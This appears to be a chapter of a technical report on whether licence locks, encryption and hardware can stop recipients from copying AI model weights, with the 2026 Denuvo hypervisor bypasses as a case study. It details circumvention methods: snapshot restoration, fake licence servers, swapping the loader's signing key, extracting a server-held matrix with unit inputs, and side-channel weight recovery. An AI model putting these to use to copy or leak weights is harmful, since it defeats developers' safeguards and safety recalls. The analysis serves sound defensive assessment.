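The lease, the saved time *m* and any count of how often the model has run are data on the recipient's machine. An administrator can copy that data, use up the lease, and put the old data back. A hypervisor makes this routine because it can save a simulated computer's entire state, including its memory, and restore it later. Companies restore saved states for ordinary reasons, such as undoing a failed update, so a developer can't treat every restoration as fraud.

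There is a general argument that software alone cannot prevent this. Let *s* be everything the machine stores, including the loader, the encrypted weights, the keys, the lease and *m*. Let *c* be the clock reading and *x* the user's request. If the program runs offline, its output is

*y* = *F*(*s*, *c*, *x*)

Suppose the program works on June 20 with state *s* and reading *c*. In September, the recipient restores *s*, supplies *c* again and enters a new request, *x*′. The program calculates *F*(*s*, *c*, *x*′), just as it would have on June 20 if the recipient had entered *x*′ then. So if it would have answered in June, it must also answer in September.

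Obfuscation and anti-debugging checks don't prevent a recipient from restoring a loader that has already accepted a lease, because the recipient doesn't have to understand or modify the loader. Fresh random numbers don't help either. They keep an old response from matching a new request, but the restored loader doesn't send a new request.

Language models are particularly easy to use in this way because their weights don't change when people use them. The recipient only has to save the model's answers somewhere else, whereas someone who restores an old copy of an accounting program loses the entries they have made since. Stoyanov and colleagues' checkpointing tool makes snapshots of the whole program, which are inconvenient for someone who wants only the weights but give a recipient what they need to restore the licensed program.

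The argument depends on three assumptions, and a developer can try to break any of them:

- **The recipient can supply *c*.** A trusted clock breaks this assumption, because the chip will report September in September.
- **The recipient can restore all of *s*.** A hardware counter that can only go up breaks this one. The loader raises the counter each time it starts and saves the new value with its other data. If the chip later says 57 and the saved data say 41, somebody has restored an old state.
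- **The program needs nothing except *s*, *c* and the user's request.** A server that takes part in every query breaks this assumption.

A chip with a hardware counter must sign the values it reports, or a modified operating system can report an old value instead. The loader must check the counter while the model is running as well as at startup, because a program restored from a snapshot resumes where it left off and skips the startup check. If the power fails after the chip has raised the counter but before the loader has saved the new value, an honest customer's data will look old. The customer also can't restore an ordinary backup without the developer's help.

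A server remains necessary for every query only if it contributes something that the recipient cannot reuse. If it sends the same key each time, the recipient can record the key, and if it only sends approval, the recipient can remove the check. The server could instead perform part of the model's calculation for each query. The model would then stop working whenever the connection failed, and the server might learn something about the recipient's data, so the recipient would lose most of the benefits of a local copy.

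"Secure software leasing" is an idea from quantum cryptography in which the vendor supplies a program as a quantum state that the customer generally cannot copy. When the customer returns the program, the vendor can check that they have kept no working version. Cryptographers know how to do this only for limited kinds of program, and the weights of today's models are ordinary data that anyone can copy.

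### Imitating the server or an approved machine

A recipient controls their own network, so they can redirect the loader's license request to a computer that approves every request. This defeats the check if the loader accepts unsigned approvals.

Signatures are the standard defense against an imitation server, which doesn't have the developer's private key *S*. However, the loader checks signatures with a public key stored on the recipient's machine. If the recipient replaces that key with their own, the loader will accept their server's signatures and reject the developer's. The defense therefore depends on how hard the loader is to edit.

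Faking the license server is harder if the real one releases the master key *M*, because the fake server doesn't have *M* to send. But a recipient who captured *M* during an earlier approved start can supply it from their own server forever.

The recipient can also make one machine look like another. Developers tie each lease to a particular machine so that customers can't share it, as some companies apparently shared the license files in phone apps. The loader may identify the machine by details such as its processor model and disk serial number. It gets these from the operating system, so a second computer that reports the same details will pass.

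A security chip with its own private key offers better protection. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and a machine that has only copied the serial numbers can't produce the signature. But an approved machine can still have its chip sign the number for another machine, and the signature doesn't show where the model is running. The server can limit the damage by allowing each chip only one lease at a time.

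### Removing the check

A recipient who can edit the loader can make it skip a yes-or-no check. Key release prevents this at the first start but gives much less protection at renewal, because the weights are already in GPU memory and the recipient only has to stop the loader from erasing them. After startup, such a system therefore usually has only a plain yes-or-no check for the rest of the session.

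Developers respond with anti-tamper software, which obfuscates the code and checks it for changes in many places so that an attacker will miss some of the checks. The time an attacker needs to find and disable them all varies enormously, as Denuvo's recent history shows.

### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo, made by Irdeto, is anti-tamper software that publishers add to PC games. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the original 2014 version lasted about a month before someone broke it, and a 2016 version lasted about a year and a half. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people were working on breaking it, and most protected games remained secure.

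Denuvo stores an activation token on each buyer's computer and may ask for a new one if the computer's configuration changes. Otherwise, players could often stay offline for months, according to Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone*. The token was in effect a saved approval for one machine, with no fixed end date. Tying approval to one machine sometimes caused problems for honest players. When players of Pragmata updated Proton, the software that runs Windows games on Linux, Denuvo counted the new versions toward a limit of five machines.

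In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a method that uses a hypervisor running beneath Windows to intercept Denuvo's requests for processor information and return false data. Crackers previously had to work out how Denuvo's checks operated and patch the game, which could take months, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026). The hypervisor method leaves the game mostly unmodified, so pirates could develop a bypass much faster.

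*Everything you were afraid to know about the latest method*, by the pseudonymous analyst Rose / Natasha 0x80000003, examines the bypass for Resident Evil Requiem, a game released on February 27, 2026. The bypass came with two approval tokens that someone had already generated, for computers with AMD and Intel processors. Its hypervisor made each player's computer resemble the one to which a token belonged, so that the approval could be reused. In the analyst's sample, the processor had a joke name that gave its speed as 1,337 gigahertz, hundreds of times faster than a real one.

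The Requiem bypass appeared about an hour after the game's release, and one for Crimson Desert circulated on launch day. Users took a considerable risk, because they had to turn off important Windows security features and give a stranger's software complete control of their computers. A company that wrote its own hypervisor to run a licensed AI model would not have to trust a stranger's software.

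At the end of March, Irdeto said it was working on countermeasures that would not require Denuvo to run beneath Windows. FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games, told TorrentFreak that Irdeto might switch to daily license checks but that pirates might get past those too.

According to Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement*, a Reddit list of Denuvo games that nobody had cracked or bypassed reached zero on April 27. The list excluded games that need an online server, and HotHardware specifies that the claim covered single-player, non-VR games. Some games came off the list because pirates had used a hypervisor to deceive Denuvo without removing it.

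The publisher 2K Games reportedly responded by requiring periodic online checks. Andreh, a developer of the bypass, found that NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns now used tokens that expired after 14 days, and other reports included NBA 2K25. According to VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM*, a game with an expired token will not load until the player goes online to get a new one, which lasts another 14 days. Techdirt objected that 2K had added this requirement to games people had already bought.

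Technology sites disagreed about whether the new tokens would work. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* says that the hypervisor cannot imitate the check because it involves an exchange with Denuvo's servers. Only the server can create a valid token, even if the hypervisor can imitate a processor. Someone who removes the check from the game's code doesn't need a token, so Tom's Hardware expected that a full crack could still succeed. Notebookcheck predicted that the new tokens would not affect the bypass.

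The argument from Tom's Hardware explains why pirates can't renew a token themselves, but they had never needed to create tokens because they reused real ones. A 14-day token still lets the game run offline for two weeks. If the game takes the date from the computer, the state-copying argument applies, and a hypervisor that can fake the processor could presumably fake the date too. Faking the date is harder if the game gets the time from Denuvo's server whenever it starts. Pirates could also share new tokens from a paying account every two weeks, but Denuvo might notice and block the account.

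Later evidence slightly supports Notebookcheck's account. DenuvOwO, a group that released many of the bypasses, updated its hypervisor bypass for NBA 2K26, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO выпустили обновления гипервизор-взломов для Monster Hunter Stories 3 и NBA 2K26*. This may mean that the group had bypassed the 14-day token, or only that it had improved a bypass for a version of the game without the token. The outcome for NBA 2K25 and Midnight Suns is unclear. 2K's next basketball game, NBA 2K27, came out without Denuvo, according to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов*.

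Full cracks also became more common. The cracker voices38 released one for Resident Evil Requiem about a month and a half after the game came out. Tom's Hardware describes Denuvo as fully stripped from the cracked game, whereas DSOGaming says it still runs in the background. Either way, the cracked game no longer depends on the result of the check. In early September, voices38 released cracks for five more games in about 24 hours, and Notebookcheck reported that a second cracker, 0xZeOn, had cracked a sixth, Far Cry 5.

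On September 14, Denuvo sued voices38 over 26 games in a California federal court, under the US law against circumventing copy protection. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) names 11 of them, including 2K's Mafia: The Old Country, but none of the three games with 14-day tokens. Denuvo did not know who voices38 was, and voices38 wrote on Reddit that everything would continue as normal.

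DenuvOwO, which the complaint did not target, disbanded within two weeks. By then it had released bypasses for more than 60 games, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026). Sobiraj also reports that a forum user suspects the releases contain the bypass's source code, which would make it easy for others to continue the work. The lawsuit may have done more than the 14-day tokens to stop this group, but it could not remove the bypasses already in circulation.

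### Why games are harder to unlock than weights

Because a game is a program, a protection company can build its checks into code that the game needs. Denuvo runs parts of a game's code inside its own virtual machine, according to Tom's Hardware. Deleting Denuvo therefore deletes parts of the game too. A cracker has to reconstruct the missing code, or leave Denuvo in place and make its checks succeed. This helps explain why even a specialist could need weeks to crack a game.

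An AI developer can protect its loader in the same way, but once the loader has decrypted the weights, the recipient doesn't need any of the loader's code. A game pirate would be in the same position if they could copy a game's levels and characters into a free program that already contained all the game's rules.

Denuvo has protected some games for weeks or months, but that is a poor guide to how long a license lock would protect model weights. A cracker has to defeat Denuvo to run a game without permission, while an approved recipient can run the model with permission and copy the weights without bypassing the license check.

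The comparison with games works better when the recipient can't read the memory, for example on a phone whose owner lacks administrator rights. The recipient then needs the developer's software every time they use the model, much as a player needs the game's code.

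## Attempts to keep the weights hidden while the model runs

An approved recipient can copy the weights because they stay in memory in plaintext while the model runs. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to hide them. Some would change only the software on the recipient's machine, while others would need new hardware or a permanent connection to the developer.

### Decrypting the weights at every use

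The smallest change would be for the loader to keep the encrypted model in memory, decrypt each tensor just before the GPU uses it, and erase the plaintext right afterwards. Only a small part of the model would be readable at any moment.

A language model needs all its weights again for every token. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, give the example of a model with 70 billion four-bit weights. The computer has to read about 38 gigabytes from memory to produce each token.

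The measurements by Zhu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what repeated decryption would cost. Their CryptoTensors prototype decrypted a tensor of 311 megabytes in about 0.055 seconds, or roughly 5.6 gigabytes per second. For a model of 64 gigabytes, that makes

64 / 5.6 ≈ 11 seconds per token

Qwen3-32B, which is about that size, took 0.1 seconds per token with the unencrypted weights already in memory. A 500-token answer would therefore take over an hour and a half instead of about 50 seconds.

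This estimate comes from a single implementation that ran on an ordinary processor and was not optimized for this purpose. AES decryption is easy to divide among processor cores, so a better program might be many times faster. But it would still have to send the decrypted weights to the GPU for every token. On the machines used to test CloakLM, the connection to the GPU carries at most 32 gigabytes per second, so moving 64 gigabytes takes at least two seconds, even if decryption is instant. Decrypting on the GPU would avoid the transfer, but the keys would then be in GPU memory.

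Decryption slows the model less in some cases. A program that serves many users at once can decrypt a tensor and use it for all their requests before erasing it. Some models also use only part of their weights for each token. One Qwen3 model has 30 billion weights but uses 3 billion per token. At two bytes each, those take up 6 gigabytes and would take about one second to decrypt.

Repeated decryption would protect against someone who copies memory at a random moment, because they would get only a fragment, but not against a recipient who records the decryption function's output. Every tensor the model uses passes through that function, so the recipient would capture all of an ordinary model's weights by the time it had produced one token. A model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token might have to generate a few pages of text before they were all captured.

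Decrypting the model for every token makes the keys easier to steal, because the loader has to keep them available for the whole session. A loader that decrypts the model only once can erase its keys afterward.

### Scrambling the memory layout

*CloakLM* leaves the weights in plaintext but scatters them around GPU memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the system translates into physical locations using a map, one page (here 2 megabytes) at a time. CloakLM shuffles the physical pages and updates the map. The inference program still finds each tensor in one piece, but someone who copies the physical memory gets the pages in a random order.

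CloakLM also loads the layers in random order and sends meaningless traffic between the computer and the GPU, which slows down anyone using that connection to copy the weights.

In tests with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, the share of address ranges that were also contiguous in physical memory fell from 91% to 2%. The attack that had rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in eight hours now failed to rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10^35) orders.

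The protection adds little overhead. A shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the researchers measured no slowdown in generation afterwards. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, and added about 9 seconds to the Llama model's loading time.

The attacker in this test worked by trial and error, but a more skilled one might need far fewer attempts. Suppose the developer made the model by fine-tuning a public one. Each 2-megabyte page holds about a million weights, most of them nearly the same as in the public version, so an attacker could identify the pages one at a time by comparing each with the public version. For 32 pages, this might take about a thousand comparisons instead of 10^35 attempts.

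An approved recipient doesn't have to work out how CloakLM has arranged the tensors, because the inference program still finds them all in the right order at their virtual addresses. A recipient who modified the program to save its tensors wouldn't notice that CloakLM was running. CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy".

### Models that are accurate only with a key

Other researchers have built the lock into the weights, so that a model gives poor answers until the user applies a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes two older approaches. Pyone et al. and Chen et al. trained models on inputs altered with a secret key, so the models work only on inputs altered in the same way. Xue et al. and Zhou et al. put the key into the weights.

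Fine-tuning can undo these older locks because it changes the weights they depend on. In the paper's comparison, people without the key got up to 87% accuracy from models locked this way.

The paper's own method, Adaloc, uses a small number of especially influential weights as the key. If θ is the list of all weights and *S* the set of chosen positions, the key is

κ = {(*i*, θᵢ) : *i* in *S*}

The developer locks the model by setting the weights at those positions to zero, and the software unlocks it by writing the original values back. For example, if a row has the weights 0.5 and −1.2 and the input is (2, 1), the correct output is −0.2. If −1.2 belongs to the key, the locked row is (0.5, 0) and the output is 1.0. Errors like this in the most influential weights spread through the later layers and ruin the answer.

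On CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 image categories, a locked model was right 1.02% of the time, about the same as random guessing. With the key, models matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. The tests covered image models such as ResNet-152 and language models such as BERT, all far smaller than today's large language models.

To update a model protected by Adaloc, the developer changes only the weights in the key, so customers download a new key and keep the rest of the file. The updated model is still useless without the key.

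Once the software has unlocked the model, though, memory contains the complete list θ, which a recipient can copy and run anywhere. They can also recover the key by checking which weights differ between the unlocked model and the locked file. The key is small, so they can easily share it with everyone who has the locked file.

The older method of altering the inputs has a similar weakness. It leaves the weights unchanged, but the recipient's machine has to alter each input before the model can use it. The recipient can copy the program that does this along with the weights.

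Adaloc is meant to stop an outsider who obtains the locked file, and it assumes that something else, such as a trusted execution environment, keeps the key safe. Ordinary encryption protects better against this outsider because an encrypted file reveals nothing about the weights, while a locked model reveals most of them and the outsider might train replacements for the rest. The replacements would only have to work well enough, not match the originals, so this attack might succeed even if reconstructing a network's missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, as an estimate cited in the paper suggests.

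### Hiding the key in obfuscated code

A developer could try to make the loader's code so confusing that nobody can extract the key from it, for example by spreading the key over thousands of small calculations instead of storing it as 32 bytes. But even if the key stayed hidden, the loader would still produce plaintext weights, which the recipient could copy.

To protect the weights, obfuscation would have to cover the entire inference program, including the weights. The customer could then enter text and receive an answer, but learn nothing else from having the program.

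In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. They used a strict standard called a virtual black box: whatever someone can work out efficiently from the obfuscated code, they could also have worked out by just running the program on inputs of their choice. The researchers then constructed programs that cannot meet this standard. In simplified form, the construction uses two long random secrets, α and β, and two functions:

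*C*(*x*) = β if *x* = α, and 0 otherwise

*D*(*P*) = 1 if *P*(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

The input to *D* is a program, *P*. Someone who can only run the two functions will almost certainly never guess α, so to them *C* seems to always return 0. But someone who has the code of *C* can give it to *D*, which returns 1 and so reveals that *C* doesn't always return 0. This works however thoroughly the developer has scrambled *C*, because the scrambled version must still return β when given α.

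The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator that meets this standard, but it leaves open whether particular kinds of program can be obfuscated. Under reasonable assumptions, for instance, a program can check a password without its code revealing the password. Barak and colleagues designed their example programs specifically to be impossible to obfuscate, so the theorem does not establish that the same is true of language models. It also does not rule out weaker standards of secrecy or address how long an attacker would need to understand a commercial product.

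The best-known weaker standard is indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to achieve this from well-studied assumptions. According to a theorem in *OML*, such obfuscation would let a developer publish a model that needs separate permission for every input, with no feasible way to forge a permission or extract a copy that runs without one. No known construction is nearly fast enough for a large language model.

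*OML* also describes a faster version that developers could use now. The developer weaves the permission check into many of the model's calculations, so that an invalid permission spoils the result, and then obfuscates the program. This adds almost nothing to the running time but has no proof of security. A recipient with some valid permissions could run the model with both valid and invalid ones and look for the calculations that differ.

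### Decrypting inside the chip

Repeated decryption is much more attractive if the chip itself does it. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes this for phones and other small devices whose main processor and AI accelerator share memory. To show that weights are exposed on such devices, Naskar loaded three small models on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact NVIDIA computer with shared memory, and recovered every weight using ordinary administrator rights.

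In Tessera, the shared memory holds only encrypted weights. A circuit on the chip decrypts them in pieces of 64 bytes on their way to the accelerator's internal memory, which the main processor cannot read. For the piece at physical address *p*, the circuit calculates

*Z* = AES(*K*, *v* ‖ ⌊*p*/64⌋)

*W* = *C* ⊕ *Z*

Here *v* is a number chosen for each model, ‖ joins two numbers end to end, and ⊕ flips the bits of the encrypted piece *C* wherever *Z* has a 1. Since the address is known before the data arrive, the circuit can prepare *Z* while it waits. On three test computers, preparing *Z* in software took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, and memory took 39 to 72 nanoseconds to respond. Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of full memory speed.

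Including the address is essential. If two pieces used the same *Z*, anyone could cancel it out by XORing their encrypted versions, because *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *W*₁ ⊕ *W*₂. Many models contain long runs of zeros, and where *W*₂ is zero, the result is *W*₁ in plaintext.

An administrator of such a device would find only encrypted weights in the shared memory. But Tessera is a design for a chip that nobody has built. Naskar also assumes that attackers cannot open the chip or learn anything from its power use and electromagnetic emissions. The package that delivers the key is tied to one device and one app, but it contains no end date, so a developer would still have to add the lease.

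The company OPAQUE relies on existing hardware. Its Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard, puts the conditions for releasing the key next to the model. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the developer releases the key only if attestation shows an approved inference program on approved hardware, and the customer has to keep the authorization current. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestation from real chips. The demonstration can therefore show that the rules for releasing a key work, but not that the hardware keeps the weights secret afterwards.

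Hardware can also protect the key without protecting the weights. Vinjam and Narukulla propose encrypting the key so that only one device's trusted hardware can decrypt it. The device would then load the decrypted weights into the inference program without saving them to disk. This would stop a customer from using the encrypted file on another machine. However, they suggest a Trusted Platform Module as one option for the hardware, and this security chip can protect a key but is much too limited to run a language model. The model would have to run elsewhere in the computer, where an administrator could read the weights unless something else protected the memory. They have not tested the proposal.

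### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

Hardware protection relies on trusting a chip instead of software, but an approved recipient may have physical access to that chip. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from NVIDIA GPUs by measuring their electromagnetic emissions, without reading any memory.

A GPU calculates a weighted sum one step at a time:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

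An attacker who knows the inputs and has already found the earlier weights knows everything on the right-hand side except *w*ⱼ. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values. For each one, the attacker calculates the new sum and how many of its bits would be 1, or would change from the previous sum. These counts affect the strength of the emissions. The attacker records the emissions for many different inputs and picks the value whose predictions best fit the recordings.

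The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and could practice on an identical device. On a Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image model. This required up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect. On a newer Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from one layer. Later layers on the newer device were harder to recover because each step combined four weights at once, which left more than 4 billion possibilities to test.

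Once the recordings were made, analyzing them took about six minutes per 16-bit weight. At that rate, a single setup would need about 365,000 years for 32 billion weights. Horvath and colleagues could not afford to extract even their complete test model, which has millions of weights, but they think a well-funded company or government could, since many computers can share the work. They expect large data-center GPUs to be more expensive to attack, possibly requiring several probes.

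For a large language model, the decryption circuit may be a more tempting target than the weights, because a Tessera key is only 32 bytes long and decrypts the entire model. Researchers originally developed this kind of power measurement to steal encryption keys from devices such as smartcards. Naskar suggests designing the circuit so that its power use reveals less about the key, but has left the measurements for a future prototype.

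### Keeping part of the model on the server

The most drastic fix is never to give the recipient the whole model. Suppose a model calculates its answer in three stages, *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃. The recipient gets *f*₁ and *f*₃, and the developer keeps *f*₂ on its server. For each token, the recipient's machine calculates *a* = *f*₁(*x*) and sends it to the server. The server returns *b* = *f*₂(*a*), and the recipient's machine calculates *f*₃(*b*).

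Even a full copy of the recipient's memory now contains only part of the model. Revocation takes effect at the next token, because the server stops responding. Setting back the clock or restoring a saved copy of the machine doesn't let the recipient avoid this, since each new request needs a new *b*.

This protection works only while the recipient cannot reconstruct the missing stage, which is easy if the stage is badly chosen. Suppose the developer keeps back a single matrix *W*, so that the server receives a list of numbers *a* and returns *b* = *Wa*. A recipient who sends (1, 0, 0, …) gets back the first column of *W*, (0, 1, 0, …) returns the second, and so on. A matrix with 4,096 columns takes 4,096 requests, about as many as the recipient's machine would send while writing 3,000 words. The server could reject such artificial inputs, but the recipient could solve for *W* from the same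 number of sufficiently varied ordinary ones.

The developer therefore has to keep back something more complicated, such as several complete layers. The recipient can still record many pairs of *a* and *b* and train a substitute. *OML* gives a formula for how many examples are enough to imitate a model:

*N* ≥ *k* × (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

In this formula, *d* measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the imitator will accept, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and *k* is a constant. The formula implies that a more complicated missing stage takes more examples to imitate, and that halving the error takes four times as many. A developer could limit requests to below the number of examples needed, but honest customers may need more for their normal work. The formula does not include the computing power needed to find a model that fits the examples, which may be the larger obstacle.

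Keeping Adaloc's influential weights on the server would be slow, even though there are so few of them. If they were spread over 64 layers, the machine would have to contact the server at least 64 times per token, which would add at least 3.2 seconds at 50 milliseconds per contact. The recipient could also work out the weights, because those in each layer would contribute to a simple weighted sum that could be solved in the same way as the single matrix.

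One exchange per token adds a tolerable delay. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a model that needs 0.1 seconds per token would take 0.15 seconds. The messages are also small, at about 8 kilobytes for 4,096 two-byte numbers. But the customer can't use the model offline and loses some privacy, because the server may be able to infer parts of the customer's text from the numbers it receives.

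*OML* tries to avoid the loss of privacy by running the whole model on the customer's machine. For each input, the machine sends the developer only *h*(*x*), a kind of fingerprint of the input, and gets back a permission that works for that input alone. This would let the developer refuse any request without seeing the data. But the customer then has all the weights, and the protection works only if they cannot separate the weights from the permission check, so the scheme faces the same difficulty as obfuscation. A server-held stage, by contrast, keeps some of the weights off the customer's machine.

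One of the constructions in *OML* would keep every weight hidden by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The recipient's machine would do all the work but couldn't read the weights or the answer. The developer would decrypt the answer for paying customers, and could read it too. *OML* estimates that this would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as running the model normally. At that rate, a token that now takes 0.1 seconds would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

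The version that the *OML* researchers actually built, OML 1.0, no longer tries to prevent unauthorized use. Before release, the developer trains the model to give secret responses to secret test questions. Companies that offer the model to the public put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then send the test questions to these public services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission for that question, it loses its deposit. For a company that fails to report a share *q* of its requests, the chance that *n* test questions catch it is

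1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Asking 50 planted questions gives a 99.5% chance of catching a company that hides 10% of its requests. The researchers could plant about 1,000 such questions in a model with 7 billion weights with hardly any loss of accuracy, and in some settings at least half survived later fine-tuning. But the recipient gets unencrypted weights, and inspectors cannot send questions to a model run in private.

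## Which recipients the locks hold against

Most people who receive a locked model will never try to copy its weights. Whether the lock is good enough depends on who does try and how much damage one of them can do.

### Six kinds of recipient

The table below assumes a well-designed scheme, in which the server releases the key and the loader requires a signed lease. It also assumes the model runs on an ordinary computer, without a trusted execution environment.

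| Recipient | Only approved recipients can run the model | Access ends on a date | Access can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who finds the encrypted file | Holds | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A careless customer | Holds if nobody breaks into their machine | Holds | Holds |
| A company bound by contract | Usually holds | Usually holds | Doubtful in a dispute |
| A customer's dishonest employee | Fails | Fails | Fails |
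| A skilled hobbyist with a license | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A state | Probably fails | Fails once it has a copy | Fails once it has a copy |

Someone who finds the encrypted weights on a stolen disk has no key, and the license server will not issue them one. They never had access, so the developer has no access to revoke.

A careless customer may undo the lock by accident, for example by leaving the master key in a readable file or keeping a snapshot of the running program in an unprotected backup. Expiry and revocation should still work on their machine, because a careless customer won't alter the loader. However, an intruder who gains administrator rights on that machine can copy the weights as easily as the customer could.

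A company bound by contract can also copy the weights, but it has a reputation and assets to lose. The lock gives the developer some help in court, because a company that deliberately edited the loader can hardly claim to have misunderstood the license. Revocation is the least reliable of the lock's functions here, because a company in a dispute may believe it is entitled to keep using the model. A company that depends on the model might also save a copy of the weights to use only if the developer goes bankrupt.

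The employee who runs that company's server has the same technical access as the company but different motives. The company would have to answer for a leak, while the employee may be angry, short of money or keen to share the weights. The company's installation can keep following the lease while the employee's copy runs somewhere else.

A skilled hobbyist has time to spare and may enjoy the challenge. They can copy the weights on their own computer, but would find it harder on a phone where they lack administrator rights.

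A state can buy access through a front company, recruit a customer's employee, seize a machine or break into the license server. Protected hardware would make this more expensive, but states can afford more than anyone else. A state that gets the weights has little reason to publish them, since that would give its rivals a copy. The theft is still serious for the developer, but it doesn't make the model available to everyone.

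### Most customers or every customer

*OML* distinguishes between making money from a model and enforcing rules about its use. A developer that wants to get paid can rely on penalties after the fact, such as a deposit that a cheating company loses. Preventing harmful output requires a check before the model answers, because a later penalty doesn't undo the harm. *OML* describes its fingerprinting system as offering "next-day security", which may suit a seller but doesn't prevent immediate harm.

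The same distinction applies to leases. A business does well if most customers renew and pay, even if a few cheat, but a safety recall, which is supposed to take a dangerous model out of circulation, fails if a single recipient publishes a working copy.

Companies that sell model protection mostly address the business problem. Thales advertises its Sentinel licensing products as "Multi-Layered AI Monetization" and recommends encryption, hardening and "tamper-proof licensing" against theft. Lunit, a customer that makes cancer-detection software, credits Thales with protecting its core technology. The evidence from phone apps and games does not support a claim as strong as "tamper-proof". But Lunit may not need protection that strong if its buyers are hospitals with no interest in taking its software apart.

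Gururaj (2026) makes a more candid sales pitch in *How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft*, an article for the security company Fortanix. Gururaj cites a Gartner survey in which 68% of organizations said that model owners were reluctant to install proprietary models on customers' premises because they feared losing their intellectual property. Encrypting the stored file does not resolve this concern, so Fortanix sells trusted execution environments. Gururaj concedes that even with these, "determined adversaries may still exploit undiscovered weaknesses". That risk is acceptable to a seller but not to someone planning a recall, who has to stop those adversaries.

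### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each of *N* recipients has a probability *p* of ever publishing the weights. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Number of recipients | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | more than 99.99% |
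| 10,000 | 63% | more than 99.99% | practically 100% |

Nobody has measured *p*, so these values are only illustrations. At *p* = 0.1%, a developer with 10,000 customers can expect about 9,990 of them not to leak the weights. Most software companies would be happy with that rate, but the chance of at least one leak is above 99.99%, so a recall would almost certainly fail. With 20 recipients and the same *p*, the chance of a leak is about 2%. It passes 50% at 693 recipients.

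*N* should count the people who can read the weights, not the contracts. If 20 customers each have 50 employees with access, and each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, *N* is 1,000 and the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

The formula also assumes that recipients act independently, which real ones don't. Suppose nobody leaks in normal times, but there is a 1% chance of some event, such as a hated price increase, after which each recipient has a 10% chance of leaking. The average *p* is still 0.1%, but with 10,000 recipients the chance of at least one leak is only about 1%, because nobody leaks unless the event occurs. The formula can therefore overstate the risk when recipients share motives. A cautious developer might still not rely on this for a recall, since it requires all 10,000 recipients to be perfectly trustworthy in an ordinary year.

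The formula underestimates the risk of a leak when there are shared tools, because they raise *p* for all recipients at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes an easy program for copying the weights, and that this program raises *p* from 0.1% to 5%. For 20 recipients, the overall chance of a leak rises from 2% to about 8%.

### One copy for everyone

In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained why a single leak matters so much. The four researchers worked at Microsoft and were writing about music, films and software. They made three assumptions:

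1. Some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

They used "darknet" to mean all the ways such copies travel, from file-sharing networks to friends swapping disks. If the assumptions are right, copy protection has to withstand its most capable user, because everyone else can wait for that person's copy. Making the lock harder for the average user to break therefore achieves very little.

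Biddle and colleagues also asked whether breaking one copy of a lock helps people break others. They called the worst systems "break once, break everywhere", and gave DVD encryption as an example. People who download a leaked copy of model weights don't have to break anything. But if several developers used the same loader, a program that copied one developer's weights would probably work on the others' models too.

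Biddle and colleagues' argument is weaker for some models than for DVDs. It covers goods that sellers distribute to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and explicitly excludes military and industrial secrets. They also thought goods sold to corporations were less at risk, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. The argument therefore fits a model that any hobbyist can license much better than one that 20 hospitals use.

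A copy is also useless without a machine that can play or run it. By 2002, any home computer could play a song. A model with 32 billion weights, quantized to 16 gigabytes, fits on a good gaming PC, but a model with a trillion weights needs an expensive server. Still, anyone can rent a server, and one person with a leaked copy could let thousands of others use it over the internet.

How well a lock works also depends on how fast copies spread. Biddle and colleagues thought that even a weak lock could work well if people shared files only within small, isolated groups, but that the best lock would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. For a model that many people want, instant spread is closer to what happened in 2023.

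### LLaMA, Miqu and later cases

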